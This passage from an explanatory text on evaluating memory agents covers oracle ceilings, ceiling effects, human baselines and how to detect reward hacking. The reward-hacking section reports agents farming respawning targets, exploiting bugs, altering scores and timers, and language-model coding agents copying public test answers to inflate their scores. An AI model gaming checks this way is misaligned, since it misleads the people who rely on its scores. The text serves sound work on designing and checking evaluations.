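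- In MazeRunner, the agent has to reach three goals in order in an unfamiliar maze, with its controls scrambled. RSM reached 80% of the goals within 500 steps, and the version without a summary reached 74%.

A high score in Key-to-Door is therefore good evidence of long-term memory, while a high score in a 500-step MazeRunner run is not.

The memory-free agent has to be trained without memory from the start. Wang and colleagues repeatedly wiped the summary of a fully trained RSM agent. On a card-counting task and a longer MazeRunner test, that agent scored well below the version trained without a summary, because it had learned to rely on the summary and had no other strategy. Using its score would have set the floor too low and made memory look more valuable than it was.

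### How movement limits the score

However clever an agent is, it still has to walk. If it moves v cells per step on average, including time spent turning, and the shortest route to the next target averages L cells, then an episode of T steps allows about

maximum count ≈ vT/L.

The flat version of Memory Maze, where the agent never has to turn, gives an estimate of L. If each move covers one cell, the shortest-path scores that Burchi and colleagues report imply average routes of about 7.3 cells in the smallest maze and 12.8 in the largest. In the 3D original, a shortest-path player needs 28.7 steps per target in the smallest maze and 45.6 in the largest. If the two versions generate similar mazes, each cell takes between 3.5 and 4 steps in 3D, however good the agent's memory is.

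Calculating L exactly would require knowing the routes in every maze, so testers usually run an *oracle*, a reference player with information that the tested agent lacks. Pasukonis and colleagues trained an agent that received the complete layout and followed the shortest path to each target. Its average score is an estimate of the maximum, and the score in a single episode can be higher if the objects happen to lie close together. This is another reason to test the oracle and the agent in the same mazes.

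An oracle can also set a ceiling for each trip. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Memo*, tested a simulated robot that had to find one object after another in a house. They scored each search as

success × shortest path ÷ the longer of the path taken and the shortest path,

where success is 1 or 0, and averaged over searches. The maximum is 1 in any house, so scores from large and small houses are easier to compare than raw counts. Unlike distance-inefficiency, this measure gives a failed search a zero.

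### Why the oracle is slightly too good

No fair agent can match the Memory Maze oracle, which has the maze layout from the first step. Pasukonis and colleagues estimate that efficient exploration should take no longer than reaching a few targets, so the highest achievable score should be within a few points of the oracle's.

Later results suggest that the loss is even smaller in the smallest maze. The best agent tested by Burchi and colleagues averages 33.8 targets there, compared with 34.8 for the oracle. Reaching one target takes about 29 steps, so exploration, wrong turns and hesitation together use up about 29 of this agent's steps per episode. This estimate is rough because both averages have sampling error and the oracle may not have moved perfectly.

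The agent probably loses more targets to exploration in the flat version, where it sees only the nine cells around it and the oracle reaches a target about every seven steps. An agent that spent fifty extra steps exploring would reach about seven fewer targets.

A fairer ceiling would give the reference player perfect memory but no advance knowledge. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, illustrate the difference with the game Battleship. An agent might learn only whether its last shot hit, see a grid of all its past hits and misses, or see the ships themselves. An agent that learns only its last result but has good memory should be able to match one that sees the grid. Seeing the ships gives an upper bound that is often out of reach. For their Battleship ceiling, they calculated the average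 score of a player that makes the best use of what its shots have revealed. The equivalent in Memory Maze would be a planner whose map fills in only as the agent sees each part of the maze.

A reference player given extra information may not set a valid ceiling if it has to learn how to use that information. Tao and colleagues compared agents controlling simulated robots on tasks where some of the position or speed readings could be hidden. On most of these tasks, agents with memory and partial readings beat memory-free agents with all the readings, partly because the two used different kinds of neural network. A gap between floor and ceiling is evidence about memory only if the agents are otherwise alike.

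### Memory Maze scores in 2022

The table shows the average number of targets per episode that Pasukonis and colleagues reported. The three learning agents, now of historical interest, had all trained for 100 million steps. "TBTT" stands for truncated backpropagation through time, which here means that Dreamer's memory carried over from one training batch to the next.

| Player | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
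|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer (TBTT) | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |

In the smallest maze, the oracle needed about 29 steps per target, Dreamer (TBTT) 30 and the human player 38. In the largest maze, the oracle needed 46, the human 59 and the best agent, IMPALA, 226.

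The human player, one person who had practised briefly, scored between 74% and 77% of the oracle's total in every maze size. The oracle therefore scored 130% to 134% of the human total, depending on the maze, which limits how far any agent can get ahead of the human. In the smallest maze, Dreamer (TBTT) scored 126% of the human total. This was 95% of the oracle's score, so its 26% lead left little room for improvement. The limit comes from the maze and the speed of movement, unlike the caps that some scorers impose on their results.

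### When good agents all look alike

A *ceiling effect* is the loss of visible differences between agents as scores approach the highest possible value. Pasukonis and colleagues' results contain an example. They also trained one version of Dreamer (TBTT) to predict where the objects were, using information that the ordinary version never received. This raised its score by 13.1 targets in the 11x11 maze, 15.9 in the 13x13 and 9.1 in the 15x15, but by only 0.7 in the 9x9, because the ordinary version was already within 1.6 targets of the oracle there.

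Scores from the smallest maze can also rank agents in the wrong order. Dreamer (TBTT) found almost ten more targets than IMPALA there, but IMPALA found three times as many as Dreamer in the largest maze.

Two years later, Samsami and colleagues hit the same ceiling with their agent R2I, which scored about the same as Dreamer in the 9x9 maze and much better in the three larger ones. Of the mazes, Gupta and colleagues tested their agent, Memo, only in the 9x9 one. There it matched a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that kept its whole history, but it did better than the transformer in the simulated houses. The ceiling may not explain this difference, since the tasks differ in many ways, but a tie in the 9x9 maze is weak evidence that two agents remember equally well.

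*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of many AI tests, found that scores near the ceiling often don't distinguish models in ways that matter in practice. It also questions the common belief that keeping test questions private prevents this problem. Memory Maze is a good illustration, since agents scored near the ceiling on its smallest mazes even though it generates a new maze for every episode.

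### Does a longer episode help?

Lengthening the episode is the easiest change, and it raises the count. At 4,000 steps instead of 1,000, the oracle would reach about 139 targets in the smallest maze. But it would still need 29 steps for each, so an agent close to the maximum rate would stay close to it.

A longer episode can make agents harder to tell apart. Suppose two agents return to known targets as fast as the oracle, but initial exploration leaves one two targets short of the oracle's total and the other six short.

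| Steps | Oracle | Careful explorer | Poor explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.8 | 32.8 (94%) | 28.8 (83%) |
| 4,000 | 139.2 | 137.2 (99%) | 133.2 (96%) |

The gap is four targets in both rows, but it shrinks from 11% of the oracle's score to 3%.

Extra time is useful for testing whether an agent's memory keeps working over a longer run. Wang and colleagues trained agents on 500-step tasks and then ran them for 4,000 steps in the same Key-to-Door room. They counted successes in each block of 500 steps so that the longer run gave no automatic advantage. The GRU in the table is an older kind of network with a fixed amount of memory.

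| Agent | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 |
| RSM without its summary | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The four agents with long-term memory performed about equally at the start but very differently by the end. RSM and the GRU sped up once they had learned the room, while Memo lost most of its gains. *Memory Gym* (2023), which made endless versions of several memory tasks, likewise found that a GRU consistently beat a transformer on those versions. A long test measures how well an agent sustains its performance, including on runs longer than any in its training. It would not distinguish between two agents that both stay close to the oracle's pace.

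### Larger mazes and harder variants

A larger maze gives the agent more to remember and makes forgetting hurt its score more, so it leaves room for improvement that a longer time limit does not. But a maze can be too large. In 2022, the two versions of Dreamer scored about the same in the 15x15 maze as a player that ignored the targets, so that maze could not show which version was better. Testing several sizes, as Memory Maze does, makes it likely that at least one suits the agents available at the time.

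Designers can also change what the agent has to do with its memory. In a harder version of Key-to-Door, Wang and colleagues changed the layout every 500 steps without resetting the agents' memory, so the agents had to notice the change and replace what they knew. RSM opened 9.4 doors per new layout, the GRU 1.6, the transformer with full history 0.8, and Memo 0.5. The version of RSM without a summary, which has no long-term memory, opened 1.9. The other three agents scored slightly below that floor, so the GRU's 1.6 doors should not be read as a small success.

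A variant of a task may not be harder in the way a tester needs. The flat Memory Maze runs much faster than the largest 3D maze, at 0.16 milliseconds per step against about 90, and its higher counts make scores less noisy. But its small mazes also leave little room above the human score. In the 9x9 maze, the oracle scores only 9% more than the human player.

### Where the test stands now

Samsami and colleagues reported in 2024 that R2I outscored the human player at every size except 15x15. Burchi and colleagues have since retrained R2I and tested it with and without further training during the episode. The percentages are shares of the oracle's score.

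| Player, 3D mazes | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 (76%) | 44.3 (76%) | 55.5 (74%) | 67.7 (77%) |
| R2I, 100 million training steps | 32.5 (93%) | 45.9 (79%) | 45.9 (62%) | 20.3 (23%) |
| R2I, 400 million | 33.7 (97%) | 52.3 (90%) | 60.1 (81%) | 42.0 (48%) |
| The same, still training during the episode | 33.8 (97%) | 52.4 (90%) | 63.0 (85%) | 54.1 (62%) |

The 9x9 maze is no longer useful for ranking strong agents, and the 11x11 maze is close to that point. The new method raised the score by 12.1 targets in the 15x15 maze and by 0.1 in each of the two smallest mazes. The largest maze is still a useful test, since the best agent reaches 80% of the human score.

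Part of the progress since 2022 comes from longer training. In the largest maze, the best score rose from 17.7 to 54.1, but the 2022 agents had trained for only 100 million steps. After the same number of steps, the best 2026 agent scored 31.5. IMPALA also improved with more training, reaching 27.7 after 400 million steps, though Pasukonis and colleagues noted that its progress was levelling off.

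In the flat mazes, where Burchi and colleagues trained every agent for 100 million steps, the picture is different.

| Player, flat mazes | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 137.2 | 215.4 | 276.6 | 311.4 |
| Human | 126.2 (92%) | 172.0 (80%) | 195.0 (70%) | 201.0 (65%) |
| Best agent | 123.1 (90%) | 200.3 (93%) | 233.4 (84%) | 244.3 (78%) |

Here agents beat the human player in the three larger sizes and fall just short in the smallest. Burchi and colleagues explain that R2I beats the human in most 9x9 episodes but occasionally fails badly. For instance, if one episode in twenty scored zero, the others would have to average about 130 for the overall average to be 123.1. A few failures can decide the ranking when scores are close to the maximum, so the spread of scores is worth reporting alongside the average.

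The two versions also show why comparing agents with people can't replace comparing them with the oracle. In the smallest 3D maze, the best agent beats the human player by 28% and is one target short of the oracle. In the largest flat maze, the best agent has a similar lead over the human player, 22%, but is 67 targets short of the oracle.

Reporting an agent's distance from the oracle, in targets or in extra steps per target, makes small differences near the ceiling easier to see without changing the test. In the smallest 3D maze, Dreamer (TBTT) needed 1.4 more steps per target than the oracle, and the best 2026 agent needs about 0.9. The extra steps fell by more than a third, while the score rose by less than 2%. But this measure doesn't make small differences more reliable. The best agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 targets between training runs, which is as large as the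 whole improvement. Exploration also accounts for some of the remaining distance.

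## Checking for reward hacking

An agent can also reach a high count by *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through behaviour that the score was not meant to reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call this reward gaming and argue that loopholes are hard to avoid because a reward usually only approximates what the designer wants. Repeated-goal episodes are especially vulnerable because an agent can keep exploiting a loophole until time runs out, whereas it could do so only once if the episode ended at the first success.

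### When a loop beats the task

Suppose the intended behaviour earns R points every L seconds, and some short loop earns r points every ℓ seconds. In a long enough episode, the loop gives the higher score whenever

r/ℓ > R/L.

In a hypothetical racing game, a lap takes 50 seconds and passes 20 targets worth 10 points each, so an agent driving laps scores 200 points per lap, or 4 per second. In one corner of the map, three targets of the same value reappear every 6 seconds, so an agent circling there scores only 30 points per circle, but 5 per second.

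If the agent needs 15 seconds to reach that corner and scores nothing on the way, it earns about 5(T − 15) points in T seconds, against 4T for racing. The two totals are equal at 75 seconds.

| Episode length | Racing | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 240 | 225 |
| 120 s | 480 | 525 |
| 600 s | 2,400 | 2,925 |

A loophole that doesn't raise an agent's score in a short episode can raise it in a long one, so a tester who extends the time limit has to check for reward hacking again.

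### The boat race in CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

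The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there instead of finishing the race, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

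The agent was better than people at collecting points, but its score is a very poor measure of racing ability. In a table of results, it would still look like a racing agent that beats people by 20%. OpenAI doesn't say how many people played or whether anyone told them to maximise points. If the players were trying to win the race, they and the agent were doing different tasks.

OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which announced a collection of over 1,000 games for training agents, reports many games in which agents farmed points instead of completing the mission. In two of them, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters got stuck in endless loops because the loops gave rewards quickly.

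### A hidden measure for the same problem

Leike and colleagues rebuilt the boat race as a tiny grid world. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the arrow's direction, and loses 1 point at every step. It can step back off an arrow square and then onto it again.

- A full lap takes 8 steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points.
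- Stepping off an arrow and back on takes 2 steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point.

An agent that completes laps and one that steps back and forth both earn half a point per step, or about 50 points in a 100-step episode. Because their rewards are the same, Leike and colleagues also recorded the agent's clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement, a measure the agent never saw. It is high for an agent that completes laps and near zero for one that steps back and forth. The two kinds of agent they trained on the visible reward both learned to step back and forth.

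The loop scored only as much as racing here, but it was easier to find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, saw the same thing when they gave language models a text version of the task with 50-step episodes. During training, the models began moving back and forth immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden measure |
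|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (two sizes), trained on the visible reward | about 22 | near 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, not trained on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, not trained on the task | −19.9 | −9.1 |

The models in the top two rows differ by about 2 points in visible reward and 48 in the hidden measure. Only the trained Qwen2.5 models are a clear case of reward hacking. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did badly on both measures, which looks more like failure than cheating, especially as the prompts never described the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its visible reward rose to 6.8 and its hidden measure to 22.0. GPT-5-mini falls between reward hacking and failure. In one episode, it kept moving between the same two squares after step 36, although it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

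### Four routes to an inflated score

An agent can inflate its score by *farming a respawning target*, as in CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, includes one from the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units.

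Farming appears in the data as many visits to few targets, often at very regular intervals. In the smallest Memory Maze, an agent that reaches 27 targets should visit each of the three objects about nine times, because the program draws the next colour at random. If 25 of the visits were to one object, something would be wrong. The tester has to record which target gave the reward each time to notice this. Farming doesn't usually produce impossibly short times between goals, because the agent actually makes every trip.

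In some games, an agent can *use a respawn as transport*. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes this in the Atari game Road Runner, where agents learn to die at a precise moment so that the game sends them back to repeat part of the first level. They score more points there than they can on the harder second level. In a maze, an agent might jump into a pit because the game returns it to a spot beside the goal. The evidence would be a cluster of deaths or resets shortly before goals, with sudden jumps in the agent's position. If the shortcut saves enough time, some intervals between goals will also be shorter than the time needed to walk.

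However, an agent that dies deliberately isn't always trying to score. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, describes it playing Pokémon and sometimes letting its whole team faint, after which the game moved the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and took half their money. The report attributes the model's behavior to mistaken information that had built up in its working notes, so the respawns would look suspicious in the logs even though the model wasn't reward hacking.

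An agent can also exploit a program bug. *Back to Basics* (2018) trained agents on Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. One agent completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game didn't move on to the next level. The platforms blinked and the agent collected close to a million points. This happened in only 8 of 30 test runs. The highest average reported for the game, 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, is about what eight runs near a million and 22 low ones would produce. When an average isn't close to the score of any actual run, there is good reason to examine the runs individually.

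In a navigation task, the minimum possible time between goals is the length of the shortest route divided by the agent's top speed. A time below this minimum can reveal a bug. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* mentions an agent that learned to slip through the walls of a level, and this check could catch the same trick in a maze. The tester needs the shortest route for each trip, not just the average, because some legitimate trips are very short.

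The most direct method is to alter the score. In another of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent has to water tomato plants and is rewarded for each plant that looks watered. If it walks to a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. Both kinds of trained agent used the bucket. This gives the maximum visible score without all the plants being watered, which can be detected only with a second measure. A more serious case comes from *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faulty computer systems. In an earlier version, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own commands on the grading machine.

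Some cases are hard to classify. In Q\*bert, another agent repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms after it. *Back to Basics* says that this cost the agent a life but earned enough points to win one back, which would make it farming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) says that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. A record of the number of lives at each step would show which account is correct.

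### Language-model agents and visible scores

Coding agents are in a similar position when a user keeps asking them to raise a score. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) studied 13 agents under this pressure. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts something from data, such as the price of a house. The agent's files included a public set of test examples with the correct answers, and the researchers kept a private set that the agent could not see. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

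They ran every agent three times on each of 34 tasks, for 1,326 runs in all, and found exploitation in 403 of them, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) Exploitation occurred in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents. Most often, the agents copied the public answers into their predictions or trained their programs on those answers. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score of 1.00 on a task about locating Japanese characters, but a private score of 0.00.

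Agents that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit more often. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds, though it rests on only 13 agents from four model families. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs, but its average rank on the private sets was only slightly above the middle. Many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, which left little time for real improvement.

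The 30% comes from a test in which the answers were in the agent's files and the default user was impatient, with messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", so it shouldn't be read as the rate for ordinary use. In smaller experiments with 12 runs per setting, exploitation had occurred by round five in 75% of the runs with an impatient user and 25% of those with a friendly one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave agents other tasks and tools, found much lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates from different tests are not comparable because they depend on the opportunities to exploit as well as the agent.

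Agents have also targeted the scoring process. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites cases collected by the testing organisation METR in which leading models exploited visible tests, reused stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed. In a repeated-goal test, an agent could raise its score by changing the timer, without getting any better at reaching goals.

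### Fixes and what they cost

Before testing any real agent, a designer can look for loopholes in the scoring with a few very simple agents that stand still, step back and forth, or circle the nearest targets. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loophole in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, because some of the tasks were deliberately impossible and the test counted doing nothing as the right answer. Simple agents take little effort to write, but they reveal only loopholes that the designer has thought of.

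*Ordered checkpoints* stop an agent from scoring repeatedly on one target, because each target gives points only when its turn comes. The changing border colour in Memory Maze has the same effect. In a race, the designer can number the checkpoints around the course. However, the order dictates a route, so an agent gets no credit for finding a better one. In the grid-world boat race, the designer could instead subtract points for moving backwards, so that going back and forth adds nothing to the score. This works only where the designer can say which direction counts as progress.

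*Random respawn* prevents an agent from waiting beside a target, because each success moves it elsewhere. It also adds luck to the scores. If this raises their standard deviation by half, the tester needs 2.25 times as many episodes for the same precision. Random respawn doesn't stop an agent from benefiting from being moved, and may even help it do so. A penalty for each self-inflicted respawn discourages this more directly. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018) describes contests in the shooting game Doom that subtracted an agent's suicides from its kills. The winner of one 2016 contest had 597 kills and 38 suicides, for a score of 559, while another agent had 13 kills and 143 suicides, for −130. The agents fired rockets in narrow spaces, so many of these suicides were probably accidents, and the penalty also punished clumsiness.

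*Rewarding each target only once* prevents farming altogether, but in the smallest Memory Maze, which has three objects, it would lower the highest possible count from about 35 to 3. The test would also no longer reward returning to a remembered place.

A *held-out measure* plays no part in training or in the visible score. Using one doesn't require changing the task, and it can detect loops, bugs and altered scores even when the tester doesn't know how they work. But someone has to design it for each task, and the agent must not have access to it. If developers use it to choose between agents, it gradually becomes another target.

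The second measure can be ordinary. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) scored Doom agents by kills per death, which an agent can raise by hiding, so it also reported the number of kills. On one map, teaching the agent to navigate raised its kills per death from 4.64 to 5.52 but lowered its kills from 167 to 138, so either figure alone would be misleading.

An agent can also score well on a hidden measure by accident. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, the agent was not supposed to resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the square that could switch it off for an object to pick up and walked onto it.

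*Reading a sample of runs* is the most flexible check. If an exploit occurs in a fraction p of runs, a random sample of n runs misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The Q\*bert bug appeared in 8 of 30 runs, so a sample of five would miss it about 21% of the time and a sample of ten about 4.5%. The tester would need to read about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding an exploit that occurs in 1% of runs. Since exploits tend to raise the score, the tester should also read the highest-scoring runs. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting outliers in pilot tests for the same reason.

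Language models can now read every run, but they make mistakes. Chen, Lau and colleagues compared their automatic judge with people on 214 rounds of work, and the two agreed on 92.1%. The judge missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported 2, so the figure of 403 is more likely too low than too high. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, models read every run and people checked each exploit the models reported. Checking the reports removes false alarms but doesn't recover exploits that the models missed.

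The reviewers also need a rule for what to count. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt even if the agent later undid it or a safeguard blocked it, but only if the agent's commands make the purpose clear. *Incident-Arena* separates attempts from exploits that earned the reward. Reviewers can use the successful exploits to find which scores are wrong, but attempts are better evidence of how an agent tends to behave.

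Testers can also tell language-model agents not to use an exploit. Chen, Lau and colleagues tried this in 12 runs. Under the usual instructions, agents exploited the public answers in all 12. They did so in 9 when told to treat those answers as part of a held-out test, and in 1 when told not to use them for training or prediction. Twelve runs give a rough estimate, but the effect is too large to be chance. The tester has to name the shortcut in advance, so this method offers less protection against shortcuts that nobody expects.

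When a tester finds a loophole, the most informative next step is to close it and rerun the same agents. The drop in score shows how much of the original result depended on the loophole. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists after the fix, along with the number of runs, the rule for identifying exploits, and whether the agent could inspect the scoring code.

### When a surprising strategy is real skill

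A strange strategy can be legitimate. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best agent in *Back to Basics* made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, breaking many bricks with one bounce. Other trained agents have found the same strategy. A designer might not have expected it, but it isn't a hack, because the aim of the game is to break bricks.

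Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could learn that stepping back and forth in the boat race isn't as valid as doing laps. If it has only the reward to learn from, it can't. The behaviour is a hack because the designer wanted to measure laps, and the same behaviour would be good play in a game about stepping on arrows. We can therefore call the score invalid without showing that the agent meant to cheat.

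Whether reward hacking matters depends on the claim someone wants to make from the score. It is true that the agent collects more points in CoastRunners than people do, but the score doesn't support the claim that it races better than they do. A useful test is to ask whether the strategy would still work if the designer repaired the feature it depends on without changing the purpose of the task. Circling in the lagoon would fail if the targets stopped reappearing, although the race would be the same. The tunnel strategy in Breakout depends on the ball and the bricks, which are essential to the game.

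Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking sometimes depends on what the score is used to claim. In the Atari game Alien, an agent in *Back to Basics* picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and eliminated them as they arrived. *Back to Basics* describes this as putting points ahead of the game's main objective, but the game does reward players with points for eliminating enemies. The behavior is skilled play if the claim is about points, but a distraction if it is about completing levels.

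The rules should settle as many of these questions as possible before anyone sees the results. *OWE-Bench* allows agents to reuse public methods and code, records ambiguous cases separately, and lists 11 borderline cases that it did not count. People who compete to finish video games quickly keep separate records for runs that use glitches and runs that don't. A tester can likewise report one score with the disputed strategy allowed and another with it blocked.

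## Measuring people on the same task

A *human baseline* is the score people get on the same task under stated conditions. Those people may be beginners, practised players or the best player in the world, and their scores can be very far apart. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) reports new human scores for 20 Atari games beside older ones. In Breakout, a professional games tester had averaged 31.8 points in 2015, while the paper's own players, amateurs who knew the games, averaged 439.7. The world record is 864, the highest score the game allows. A learning agent from 2018 scored 612.5, well above both averages but far below the record.

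A newcomer's average score shows how well a typical person does when first trying the task. A practised player's average shows what someone can reach with a given amount of practice, and a record shows the best anyone has done, usually after many attempts. The choices below determine which of these a baseline measures.

### Whom to recruit

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software researchers use to run Atari games as tests, measured a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games. Its baseline was this person's average score over five episodes of each game. The best-known Atari baseline, from 2015, came from a professional tester and covers 49 games.

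Memory Maze's player was in between, with experience of first-person computer games but none of the task. This suits a memory test, because someone who can already steer in 3D will miss few targets because of trouble with the controls. Someone who rarely plays such games would probably score lower, at least at first. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that the mazes are challenging but solvable for average human players. Their player's results show that the mazes are solvable, but they did not test an average player.

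Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a much broader group: a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). They want to capture both the full range of human ability and the knowledge and skills that people usually develop only in adulthood and through formal education.

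Such a sample is a good choice for comparing a system with people in general, but in Memory Maze it would include many people who struggle with the controls, and their low scores would be a poor measure of their memory. A tester could check for this by having everyone also play a few episodes with a map on the screen, since anyone who is still slow with the map has a problem other than memory.

Another option is to recruit people with two levels of experience. *VISTA* (2026) describes this approach in GameWorld, a test that uses browser games, where the participants were two computer science graduate students. The novice had never seen the games, while the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls. Both attempted all 170 tasks under the agents' limit of 100 actions per task. *VISTA* uses the novice's results as its reference for first-time play, though a computer science student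 is already familiar with computers.

The sample can also change after recruitment. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, required participants to beat a practice game within ten minutes and analyzed only completed games. These restrictions are reasonable for studying how people learn, but they would make a baseline for typical people too high. If a fifth of the players in a maze test gave up and scored zero, leaving them out would raise the average by 25%.

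### How many people, and at what cost

People differ from one another, as mazes do, so running more episodes with the same person can't replace testing more people. If every episode uses a new maze, the variance formula for testing an agent in several mazes also applies to people, with people in place of mazes.

The Memory Maze player's scores in the smallest maze had a standard deviation of about 5 targets from episode to episode. Nobody has measured how much people differ from one another there. If that standard deviation were also 5, the standard error of an estimate for people in general would be:

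| People | Episodes each | Total episodes | Standard error (targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.7 |

Spreading a fixed number of episodes across more people always gives a more precise average. But people who play only once have had little practice, so this works mainly for a baseline of newcomers.

For short games, testing many people adds less expense than is usually assumed. The Memory Maze player recorded ten episodes in each of four maze sizes, which takes nearly seven hours at four steps a second. In the same total playing time, 100 people could each have played one episode in the smallest maze. The extra cost would have come only from recruiting and instructing them, and from any practice.

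AI GameStore, another collection of games that *VISTA* uses, did something similar. It recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned each of them ten games, with two minutes per game. Total play time was only about 35 hours. The objection is much stronger when one attempt takes a specialist half a day.

### Practice, instructions and pay

The Memory Maze player first played several episodes to get used to the task and the controls. The Atari tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each.

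People can't practise a task for as long as agents train on it. The Memory Maze agents of 2022 trained for 100 million steps, which at four steps a second would be 289 days of play without a break. But people start with decades of experience of seeing and finding their way around. Because their experience can't be made equal to an agent's, the tester should report how much practice people had and whether they were still improving. If a player's counts are still rising in the tenth episode, their average understates what they could do with more practice.

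People also get practice from the recorded episodes. Someone who played the Memory Maze sizes from smallest to largest would start the 15x15 maze after more than four hours of recorded play. A tester with several people can vary the order so that the same size does not always benefit from this practice.

Pasukonis and colleagues told their player to concentrate and aim for the maximum score. This instruction matters because an agent is trained only to maximize its score, whereas a person may explore out of curiosity or try to win a race in a game scored by points. The tester should also explain the rules. An agent can learn during training that the objects never move within an episode, but a person who hasn't been told may spend the first few episodes finding out.

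Pay can reinforce the instructions. A participant on a flat fee earns the same for 5 targets as for 25, so they have little reason to keep trying once they are tired. A small bonus for each target gives people the same aim as the agent. It also gives them the same incentive to exploit loopholes, so their runs need the same checks for reward hacking.

Asking people to do something besides the task can lower their scores. Participants in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* had to think aloud throughout, and the software reminded them to speak after about ten seconds of silence. Thinking aloud is useful for studying their reasoning, but it could slow down a player who has a time limit.

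### The same view, controls and clock

People and agents play under *matched conditions* if they have the same view, controls, action rate, information and clock. Arranging this takes some care, even in a simple maze.

The Memory Maze documentation on PyPI describes a mode for human players, which the researchers used to record their human baseline. It can show the maze at 64 by 64 pixels, as the agents see it, or at 256 by 256, which has 16 times as many pixels. The documentation doesn't specify which resolution the player used for the baseline. A sharper image might help a person recognise a distant object, which would save steps without requiring better memory.

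People can also get information from outside the screen. A player who sketches the maze on paper no longer has to remember it. The agent can't take notes, so in a memory test the tester should either forbid notes or give the agent an equivalent.

Giving people and agents the same time to act is harder. The Atari tester played at the normal 60 frames a second, but for an agent the game pauses after each frame until the agent has chosen an action. Zhang and colleagues put human reaction time at 250 to 300 milliseconds. In one of their Breakout examples, the player acted 17 frames after the action was needed and lost a life.

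They therefore made the game pause at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames a second, a third of normal speed. In the game Frostbite, one simple decision took a player 217 milliseconds and a complicated one took 1,158. At normal speed, about 70 frames would have passed during the complicated decision.

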